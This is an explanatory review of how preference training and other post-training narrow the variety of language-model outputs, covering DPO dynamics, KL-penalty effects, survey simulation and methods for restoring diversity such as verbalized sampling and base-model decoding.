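When raters reject "pewter", the words "calm" and "grey" also lose probability, though nobody rejected them. "Blue" gains 0.079, and less than half of that comes from "pewter". Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, and the logit of "blue" rises the most because "blue" was already the most likely word. Rejecting "blue" has the opposite effect, and even "pewter" gains a little probability.

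A formula from RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, explains the difference. For a small step against one word, another word gains probability only if

p(other word) + p(rejected word) > Σ p(i)²

For the sea words, the sum on the right is 0.365. When "pewter" is the rejected word, "blue" passes at 0.55, but "calm" fails at 0.35 and "grey" fails at 0.20. Every other word passes when "blue" is the rejected word.

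RRV and colleagues then work out which words gain probability when several are about equally common and the rest share a small tail. Suppose four common words hold 99% of the probability. A small training step against one of them gives the other three a proportional increase about a hundred times as large as a rare word's. RRV and colleagues see this as useful in mathematics, where the common alternatives can be different ways of solving a problem. But it works against unusual words, which gain almost nothing when a common word is rejected and usually lose probability when another rare word is rejected.

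Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a simple model making a single prediction, a training step that penalises one outcome lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other outcome. They expect, but do not prove, that likely outcomes tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected outcome was already improbable. A language model predicts many tokens with shared weights, and DPO also raises the probability of preferred answers, so the effect on any particular word is less certain.

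They tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these log-probabilities fell in the DPO runs they report, including those of the preferred answers. To see where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Eight passes of supervised training raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from about −130 to −90.

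This is strong evidence that long DPO training concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. But Ren and Sutherland measured whole answers and the most likely tokens, not individual unusual words. They also trained for eight passes, which gave the effect a long time to build up.

They then tried to weaken the effect by including the rejected answers alongside the preferred ones in the supervised training, which made the rejected answers more probable before DPO began. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO, as the theory predicts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the ordinary model.

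The squeezing effect therefore depends on how developers choose rejected answers. A fixed dataset often contains answers that another model or a person wrote, and the trained model may give these answers a low probability. If developers collect new answers from the model itself, the rejected ones are usually more probable, as when raters reject "blue". This may help explain why iterative DPO preserved more variety than ordinary DPO in the RLHFlow models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, likewise attributes the effect to poorly controlled pressure on rejected answers, not to preference training in general.

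### Small differences in reward

Even a tiny preference for the common answer can have a large effect if the KL penalty is weak. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the odds that people prefer A to B are exp(R(A) − R(B)). A 51:49 split then corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04. The formula for the optimum gives A these shares of the answers:

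| β | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answer A | 51% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally typical alternative. A reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so even random errors in its scores could make one answer far more likely than the rest. That answer need not be the common one, but if typicality bias gives common answers a slight advantage, a small β magnifies it.

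#### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty distorts preferences. They want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. With a penalty weight of β = 1, RLHF does this only if the reference model gives all answers the same probability. Otherwise, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are the raters' odds of preferring it multiplied by the reference model's odds of giving it.

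A reference model asked to suggest a drink might say "coffee" 90% of the time and "tea" 10%. If 70% of raters prefer tea, the odds for coffee after training are 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9, so the trained model still suggests coffee 79% of the time. If the reference model never suggests tea, the trained model won't either. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear, preference collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL divergence with another of the same general type doesn't prevent it.

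This kind of collapse mostly preserves an existing imbalance. In the example, preference training makes tea more common, raising it from 10% to 21%. The argument explains why a rare answer may stay rare after preference training, but not why it would become rarer.

The evidence that reference models strongly favour one answer is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt and found that the reference model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two long answers can have very different probabilities even if the model writes a great variety of texts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain the result.

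Xiao and colleagues' alternative replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which would make the optimum match the raters' preferences exactly. But it also removes the reference model's protection against nonsense. After this training, answers written by OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Such a high value suggests garbled text. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the reference model as a filter and rewarded entropy only for answers above a minimum reference probability. This filter protects variety among plausible answers but could exclude the rarest ones.

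#### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that common settings of KL-regularized training tend to have a target distribution with a single peak, so a model that reaches the target perfectly will still lack variety. One reason is that with a small β, slight differences in reward concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answer. The other is that a rare answer stays less likely than a common one when both receive the same reward.

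Only the first reason explains a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as varied if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so by their standard the distribution over sea words lacks variety even before training. With equal rewards, training leaves "pewter" a tenth as likely as "blue", the same ratio as in the reference model. This doesn't give a developer who wants every good answer to be common what they want, but it doesn't make the chat model differ from its reference model.

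Other researchers object to the word "collapse" or give a different cause. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model also has one at the KL-penalized optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, even though nobody would ever see it.

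*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" form averages over the model's own answers, so it penalizes the model only slightly for omitting an answer that the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the direction matters mainly when a model is too inflexible to match its target, since a flexible model can match a target with many peaks using either form. They also show that using the "forward" form in the penalty doesn't guarantee a varied target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model too inflexible to represent the distribution that removes wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the right ones. A small β can drive such a model towards a few answers it can reliably get right.

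### When training narrows equally good answers

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 in a required format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Because the two numbers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting proportions of 1s and 2s. But across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one number. In most of them it was 1, which was more likely at the start.

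Preference training could favour the common answer because of how it approaches the optimum. The model samples that answer more often, so training reinforces it more often. Suppose a model writes "1" 50% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and something invalid 20% of the time. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so a valid answer scores 0.2 above average. An average step of size 1 then raises the logit of "1" by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and that of "2" by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.67 to 1.73, and further steps increase it.

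*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this process, with no KL penalty and a separate logit for each type of solution. The correct solution that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability, even though any mixture of correct solutions would score just as well. A KL penalty should in theory pull the proportions back towards their starting values, but a weak one may do so too slowly to matter. Chance can also decide which answer gets ahead early, which would explain why a few runs settled on 2.

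GX-Chen and colleagues' proposed correction adds a bonus to good answers that the reference model finds unlikely:

bonus = β ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Here z is a common, good answer. This is typicality bias in reverse, with α equal to −β. It makes γ zero, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. With the bonus, many runs learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often.

The result was less clear on open-ended requests. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model, the bonus made its wording more varied than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 or 0.193 with the bonus, depending on the form of the KL penalty, and to 0.192 or 0.193 with two ordinary methods. So changing the target in this way didn't restore the lost variety in meaning.

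### Words that become too common

Under the formula for the optimum, a rare word can also become common. "Pewter" becomes as likely as "blue" if its reward is higher by β ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3β. That difference is 0.23 when β = 0.1, but only 0.0023 when β = 0.001. With a weak KL penalty, a slightly higher reward can therefore be enough to make an uncommon word common.

"Delve" is the best-known example. A popular explanation is that AI companies hired many annotators in Nigeria, where the word is more common in written English. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for this influence in Meta's models. The data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI's services, so Nigerian annotators may have influenced Llama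 2 Chat but probably not Llama 3.1.

Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same prompts, and compared the frequencies of two-word sequences in their answers with those in Nigerian and American English. The base models were at similar points between the two varieties. Post-training moved Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 further away. Llama 2 Chat also tended to write "it is" and "is not" instead of contractions, as formal Nigerian English does. A general push towards formality in post-training can't easily explain this, because Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions.

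The comparison doesn't isolate the annotators' influence. Meta could have changed its instruction data and other parts of post-training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American collections may differ in subject matter as well as style. Even if annotators influenced the style, they could have done so by writing example answers, choosing between answers, or both. For evidence on preferences in particular, Chooi cites Juzek and Ward, who found that RLHF affects a model's choice of words.

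The counts for "delve" are too small to settle the question. The number of two-word sequences containing it rose from 1 to 7 between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and from 2 to 12 for Llama 3.1, in samples of roughly 220,000 to 260,000 sequences. Post-training seems to have made the word more common in both models, including the one that probably had no Nigerian annotators. Both chat models also used it more than twice as often as the Nigerian texts did, so copying the annotators' vocabulary would not fully explain the counts.

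## Is the narrowing a fault, or the removal of bad text?

The narrowing is partly a fault and partly the removal of bad text. A base model gives some probability to wrong or incoherent text, and removing that probability helps a user who wants one reliable answer. But post-training also lowers the probability of good answers that are merely uncommon. That loss matters most when people need many different answers, as in fiction, simulated surveys and repeated attempts at a hard problem.

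### One good answer every time

If a user asks whether a claim is true, and the claim is 80% likely given what the model learned, a model that imitates human writing might say "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the other 20%. Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that a chat model should instead say "probably" every time. He was commenting on Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), where Janus described the narrowing of text-davinci-002. In his view, text-davinci-002 was meant to do what the user asked as well as it could, rather than to sample from everything a person might have written.

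If claims of this kind are true 80% of the time, a model that answers "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time. Always answering "probably" is better still, because it also shows the user how sure to be. In this case, the constant "probably" is more informative than the mixture of "yes" and "no", even though it lowers the entropy of the answers from 0.72 bits to zero.

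Christiano also listed reasons to want the variety back. He expected that text-davinci-002 was not capable enough to say "probably" reliably and would say "yes" every time. That would hide its uncertainty, which people can read from a base model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were far more common in chat models than in their base models, which suggests that this is a real problem.

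A lower temperature can give a base model some of the same reliability, as the exam results from Yang and colleagues showed. Christiano replies that low temperatures cause problems of their own, so it is better not to need them.

### Acting and predicting

Li and colleagues give a more general reason for narrowing. A base model only has to predict the next word of a text, while a chat model has to produce a whole coherent answer. They argue that it can do so only if it can largely predict what it will write later. For example, an answer that promises four reasons will fail if the model is likely to change the subject after two.

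If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the text incoherent, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of becoming incoherent. Li and colleagues think the real risk for base models is higher than this calculation gives, because a model that has made one mistake continues from it.

They put the argument in terms of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to define the value of a situation:

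V(s) = max over a { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, R is its immediate reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. P is the chance that the action leads to the next situation, s′. Suppose one ending of a story is worth 10 and another is worth 4. A writer with full control gets 10, while a writer who reaches the better ending only 70% of the time, and the other ending otherwise, can expect 8.2. More control never lowers the value of the best plan, so training for reward favours text whose continuation the model can control. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why chat models keep returning to the same anchor spans, safe passages that earned high rewards before.

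To look for signs of planning, the researchers trained a simple linear predictor on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B and of its chat version to guess tokens up to three positions beyond the next one. It did better on the chat model's own text than on the base model's, but this is weak evidence of planning because narrower text is easier for any predictor to guess. A second test partly addresses this problem. The researchers chose settings that made the 70B chat model's short phrases about as varied as the base model's, and the base model was still less confident, even on text made only of its own most likely tokens.

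The argument explains why a chat model's own answers should be predictable. It explains less well why chat models got worse at predicting other people's text, because a network can use the context to distinguish a page of a novel from its own reply. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must still give up some of one ability to gain the other. The two changes occurred together in the models they tested, but this doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. They suggest that future systems could combine a model that predicts with one that acts.

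### Canopy Entropy

A chat model could have fewer choices at each word and still be able to write as many different answers, if its answers are longer. Cheng and colleagues designed Canopy Entropy to include this possibility. At each step, it takes the entropy of the model's next choice, counting "stop here" as one of the options. It then adds these entropies over the whole answer and averages over many answers:

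CE = E[ Σ H(Zₜ | Gₜ, X) ] = H(N | X) + H(Y₁ … Y_N | N, X)

X is the prompt, Gₜ is the text so far and Zₜ is the next choice. The right-hand side splits the total into uncertainty about the length N and uncertainty about the words given that length. The exponential of the total is the effective number of complete answers.

The team tested three pairs of base and chat models on four tasks, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives the total entropy before and after post-training, in natural-log units:

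| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56 → 41 | 458 → 108 | 487 → 57 |
| Programming | 207 → 81 | 326 → 126 | 492 → 16 |
| Completing a passage | 826 → 112 | 969 → 188 | 1,084 → 513 |
| Stories | 445 → 454 | 1,320 → 471 | 692 → 892 |

The total fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were for stories, and Qwen's rise of 2% is within the margin of error. Gemma's rise of 29% comes entirely from longer stories. The published figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, while its effective number of choices per token fell from 8.0 to 2.2. The chat model can therefore write a larger number of different stories, even though an unusual word is less likely at any given point.

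Cheng and colleagues defend post-training mainly on the grounds that the entropy remaining in chat models is more closely tied to meaning. They used a regression to estimate how strongly entropy per token predicts differences in meaning between answers, after accounting for length and task. The slope, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for chat models. Starting from an average embedding distance of 0.20, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy would raise the distance to about 0.33 for a base model and 0.65 for a chat model. On this reading, much of a base model's entropy reflects wording or noise, while a chat model's more often reflects differences in what is said.

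The slope is compatible with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that chat models vary their wording while repeating the same meaning, because it measures how variety in meaning changes with entropy, not how much variety there is. In the same regression, chat models' answers were less varied in meaning than base models' answers at average entropy and equal length.

Low entropy alone may also explain the steeper slope. Chat models mostly have low entropy, and the first few real alternatives probably add more variety in meaning than later ones do, so any model with low entropy might show a steep slope, whatever its training. The result held with other embedding models and other forms of the regression, but Cheng and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal.

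### Removed errors and lost correct answers

Some tasks allow a direct test of whether the lost variety was worth having. For example, a base model might give 16 answers to a mathematics problem, eight of them correct by three different methods and eight wrong in eight different ways. A chat model that gives 16 correct answers by the same three methods has lost only the variety among wrong answers, whereas one that uses a single method every time has also lost correct ways to solve the problem.

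Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks with automatic checks. They first measured the average embedding distance among all 16 answers, and then among the correct ones only. The part of the drop that remained among correct answers is narrowing that the removal of errors can't explain:

| Task | Share of the drop that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about form) | 83% |
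| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | less than 10% |

The order makes sense. An answer passes IFEval if it follows rules such as a minimum length. A huge range of texts would therefore count as correct, and most of the lost variety was among them. A short programming problem has far fewer good solutions and many ways to fail.

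The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing, because embeddings made for ordinary prose can miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The Think model scored 0.53 on HumanEval, which they describe as homogeneous. They compare this with 0.89 for less heavily trained models, but that score comes from MBPP, so the two numbers don't show how much structural diversity fell on either test.

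Post-training removed errors that mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted a single answer. On GSM8K's school math problems, every model, including the base model, found the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of problems. The base model could evidently solve most of them, but its first attempt was often wrong, while the Think model's seldom was. Making the correct answer reliable is the strongest measured benefit of post-training in these results.

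A model can become more reliable without losing this much variety, though. In experiments, a model tuned with GEM, the alternative loss for instruction tuning, gave more varied answers than an ordinarily tuned one and was about as accurate on a single programming attempt.

### Repeated attempts at a hard problem

People often have a model try a problem many times and keep any solution that passes a check. Even a low probability of success can then be useful. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will work. If post-training cuts the 5% to 1%, that chance drops to 15%.

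When there is no way to check answers, people can sample many and take the most common one. This majority voting works best when the wrong answers vary. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time. If one spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the correct answer will win a large vote. If the other always gives the same wrong answer, that answer will win with about 60% of the vote.

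On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, so this comparison exaggerates the harm from narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues make a fairer comparison on a set of algebra problems, using two models that were each about 49% accurate on a single attempt. One was a Think model with its reasoning turned off, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The directly trained model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in more than variety, but the result is what we would expect from the voting argument.

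Variety can change which model scores higher. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt and the final Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%.

Voting can also lower accuracy. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. On these questions, the majority answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because voting favors whichever answer is most common.

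### Poems and stories

Creative writing has no correct answer, so the split between errors and good answers doesn't apply. West and Potts asked people instead. They had the 70B base version of Llama 3.1 and two of its chat versions, Meta's own and the full Tülu 3, write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each model. Separate groups of comparisons asked which poem was more original, which was more pleasant, and which the rater preferred. The table shows which model wrote the winning poem in each of the four contests:

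| | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The raters noticed the base model's originality, but its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If preference training rewards the same tastes, it will push models towards pleasant poems but not towards original ones.

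In the coffee contest, the base model's example poem uses "adenosine", "neurotransmitters" and "synapses", while the examples from both chat models mention aroma and morning. One poem per model is weak evidence, and the whole experiment is small, with only 60 comparisons per contest, or eight per poem. Still, if the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests only about once in 81 tries.

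Judging texts one at a time also misses the loss of variety. A judge model nearly always preferred the final Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's, although the final models' stories were much more alike. Someone who reads one story is better off, but a magazine that receives a thousand is not, because they repeat the same few plots.

Christiano saw this problem in the training method. A reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt, but what people want from an answer depends on what other copies of the model are writing. The thousandth story with the same plot is worth less than the first, but an ordinary reward model gives both the same score.

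On questions where people reasonably disagree, the narrowing could also remove points of view. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. Its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or just inconsistency.

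### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of people in surveys. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer a survey question as that person, and treat the reply as one respondent's answer. Jang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-4o with 100 five-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They had the model answer every question as each of 100 imaginary people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and political party.

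In one experiment, which put each question to the same imaginary person 50 times, 57% of the combinations of question and person gave an identical answer every time. This alone isn't a fault, since a real person might also be consistent. But each description fits thousands of real people, who disagree with each other. If every group in a country favours a policy by 60% to 40%, a model that always gives each group's most likely answer will produce a survey in which everyone is in favour. The total variation distance between the simulated and the real survey would be 0.40.

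The measured error was about that large, with the combined answers at an average distance of 0.46 from the real Pew results. GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so the test can't show how much of this error comes from post-training. In the same researchers' comparisons of open models, every chat model was further from the requested odds than its base model, which suggests that post-training contributes to the error.

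Simulated survey respondents also have faults besides a lack of variety. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to create 554,940 imitations of the 9,249 people in a 2012 US survey on the arts, and asked each imitation which of 17 kinds of music it liked. The imitations liked too many kinds, and the links between one taste and another were badly distorted. Differences by sex and race looked like caricatures of the real ones. Some of these errors, such as liking too many kinds, are biases that more random answers would not correct. The study did not test any base models.

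GPT-4o contained more information about public opinion than its simulated respondents' answers showed. Jang and colleagues also prompted it once per question, without simulated respondents, to estimate the percentage of the population that would choose each answer. The average distance from the real results fell from 0.46 with simulated respondents to 0.22 with direct estimates.

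## Can the uncommon words be recovered?

Users and developers can recover much of the lost variety between answers, but there is little evidence that they can recover individual uncommon words. Raising the temperature usually fails. Asking for several answers at once, using the base model as well, and changing the training work better, though some reduce quality or need more computation. Prompting without a chat template and GEM, the alternative loss for instruction tuning, also help.

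### Why temperature often fails

Temperature τ divides every logit, so two options whose logits differ by g have odds of exp(g/τ). A 70:30 split means odds of 2.33, and ln 2.33 is 0.85, so reaching that split would require a temperature of g/0.85.

Jang and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-4o at 14.75 nats (natural-log units) on the choice with stated odds of 70:30. A 70:30 split would therefore need a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the second option would appear only about once in 1,600 answers. Without the stated odds, the gap was 6.5 nats. GPT-4o apparently used the 70% as a cue for which answer to give. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it switched to the other option every time.

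A higher temperature limit wouldn't help, because raising the temperature also makes every other token more likely. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below the top one. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is negligible. At 17, each is about a sixth as likely as the top option, so the two valid options together have less than 0.01% of the probability.

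Smaller increases do less damage but also achieve less. On 13 survey questions, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the average distance between its simulated respondents and the real results from 0.479 to 0.463. Even a small increase can do a lot of damage in long texts. In the earlier 500-token example, raising the risk per token from 0.1% to 1% would cut the share of coherent answers from 61% to less than 1%.

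Temperature also does nothing to stop two answers from expressing the same idea. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) proposes drawing a large pool of answers and choosing a varied set from it. The method favours sets whose answers are probable and whose embeddings point in different directions. For two answers with cosine similarity c, the weight for variety is 1 − c². This is 0.10 for a similarity of 0.95 and 0.75 for 0.50, so the method is nearly eight times as likely to pick the less similar pair if quality is equal. On school mathematics problems, it made the chosen answers more varied but barely changed how often at least one was correct.

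The method can't choose an answer that isn't in the pool. Chat model A from the sea example writes "pewter" 0.7% of the time, so a pool of 100 answers would include the word only about half the time.

### Describing instead of sampling

A chat model can often describe a distribution that it can't sample from. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, using the five distributions from their tests of open models. Eight prompts asked for one outcome at a time. Some of these included a description of the model's bias, examples or an instruction to reason first, but the average total variation distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Of the other two prompts, one asked for a list of 20 outcomes and the other asked for the probabilities. Both had an average distance of 0.03.

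One of the eight prompts told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and choose the first option if the number was below 0.70. This method works if the numbers are truly random, but on this task GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose the first option every time.

The distance of 0.03 overstates what GPT-4o had learned, because the prompt gave the odds and the model only had to repeat them in another form. The survey results are better evidence, because describing the population halved the error even though the prompt didn't contain the answer.

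Post-training seems to have left this ability intact. When asked for lists, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average distance of 0.08 and the chat version 0.06, although the chat version was much worse at sampling. Five other chat models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also described the five distributions almost perfectly, but when they sampled, their distance was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases.

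However, the items in a described list are not independent draws. GPT-4o's lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, and the ten lists for each task had nearly the same order. The model seems to construct each list to have the right proportions. When the researchers asked for a one-item list, the original failure returned.

Someone who needs independent draws can ask the model for the probability of each option and have an ordinary program draw from them. This is practical for a choice among five options but not for stories, because nobody can list every possible story with its probability.

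### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of the narrowing, turned this idea into a prompt for open-ended requests. Their Verbalized Sampling prompt instructs the model to write five responses, sampled at random from the full distribution, and to give a numeric probability for each. Another version asks for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, comes after these instructions.

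The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage, across several chat models:

| | Single answers | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. Asking for a list produced most of the gain, about 60% on stories and nearly 90% on jokes, and asking for probabilities added a smaller amount. A list helps because the model generates each new answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

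Zhang and colleagues also compared the method with a base model, using poems by the 70B version of Tülu 3. The base model had a variety score of 45.4. After DPO, single answers scored 10.8, while answers from Verbalized Sampling scored about 30, or 66.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized Sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the variety that post-training had removed.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the poems, stories and jokes, and rated the poems from Verbalized Sampling about as highly as those from other prompts. Human raters judged only how different the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difference between pairs of jokes at 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality, especially in smaller models, which also gained less variety. In larger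 models, having the model reason first or asking for more answers over several turns avoided the drop.

Some uses need one answer at a time, such as a simulation in which each imaginary person replies separately. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the question and the order of the options. This reduced the error of GPT-4o's simulated surveys from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended questions, such as what a person's occupation is, rewording raised the entropy of four smaller models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, or about 2.7 times as many effective answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

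### Combining a chat model with its base model

A program can also use the base model's probabilities while the chat model writes. Peeperkorn and colleagues call their version conformative decoding. At each token, it first applies nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 to the chat model's distribution, which removes the least likely tokens. It then scores each remaining token:

score = γ ln p_chat + (1 − γ) ln p_base

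Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples from them. Peeperkorn and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which gives the two models equal weight. In their formula, a higher γ gives more weight to the chat model, so lowering γ should add variety, although they write that raising it would.

Combining the base model in the sea example with chat model A gives:

| | Base model | Chat model A | Conformative decoding |
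|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| calm | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.285 |
| grey | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.101 |
| pewter | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 |

"Grey" regains some of its lost probability, but the first step removes "pewter" entirely. The method can therefore restore moderately uncommon words but not the rarest ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried combining the models before removing any words, which added more variety but often produced poor text.

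Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on stories by five chat models. Variety rose significantly for four of the models, and the stories remained about as close to human ones as before. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied, although its stories as a whole covered more of the range of human stories. The researchers describe the gains as modest.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) switches between the two models instead of averaging them. In one version, the base model chooses the next word when it is unsure, meaning its top probability is below a threshold, and the chat model chooses otherwise. Another rule has the chat model choose function words such as "and". The text becomes more varied, whereas it became narrower in Yang and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which the chat model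 supplied words where the base model was unsure.

Switching can bring back "pewter". The base model's top word after "The sea was" has a probability of 0.50, which is below a threshold of 0.60. With that threshold, the base model would generate the next word, and "pewter" would have its original 5% chance unless another sampling setting removed it.

In a preliminary test with ten answers per prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.13 distinct answers and the chat version gave 2.58. However, a reward model scored the chat model's answers higher, at 7.62 compared with 1.28 for the base model's. On a combined measure of variety and quality, the best switching rule was 21.3% better than the strongest other method that needed no further training. Human evaluations supported the result.

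Both methods require the base model, which many companies don't release, and running two models takes more computation. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) avoids this by training a single model to insert a marker that begins a passage in a freer style, closer to the base model's. Human raters judged this model's stories more creative than the ordinary chat model's in 70.3% of cases.

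### Training on many valid answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) changed the examples used for supervised training. They collected more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as predicting people's survey responses, writing poems in a given form and drawing numbers from a distribution. Each training example describes a task and lists several answers in random order. The model trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss, in a single pass.

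When predicting the first answer, the model has only the description, so it learns to match its probabilities to the distribution of valid answers, as in pretraining. On later answers, it learns to adjust to the earlier examples. This addresses the problem of having only one reference answer per prompt.

Sorensen and colleagues tuned base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They then asked for things that a program could check, such as a prime number or a make and model of car, 100 times each. The table gives the average number of distinct valid answers:

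| Prompt | Base model | Chat model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the base models mostly gave invalid answers and the chat models repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning avoided both problems. But a base model did nearly as well with three examples in the prompt, so much of the method's advantage comes from teaching the model to follow a description.

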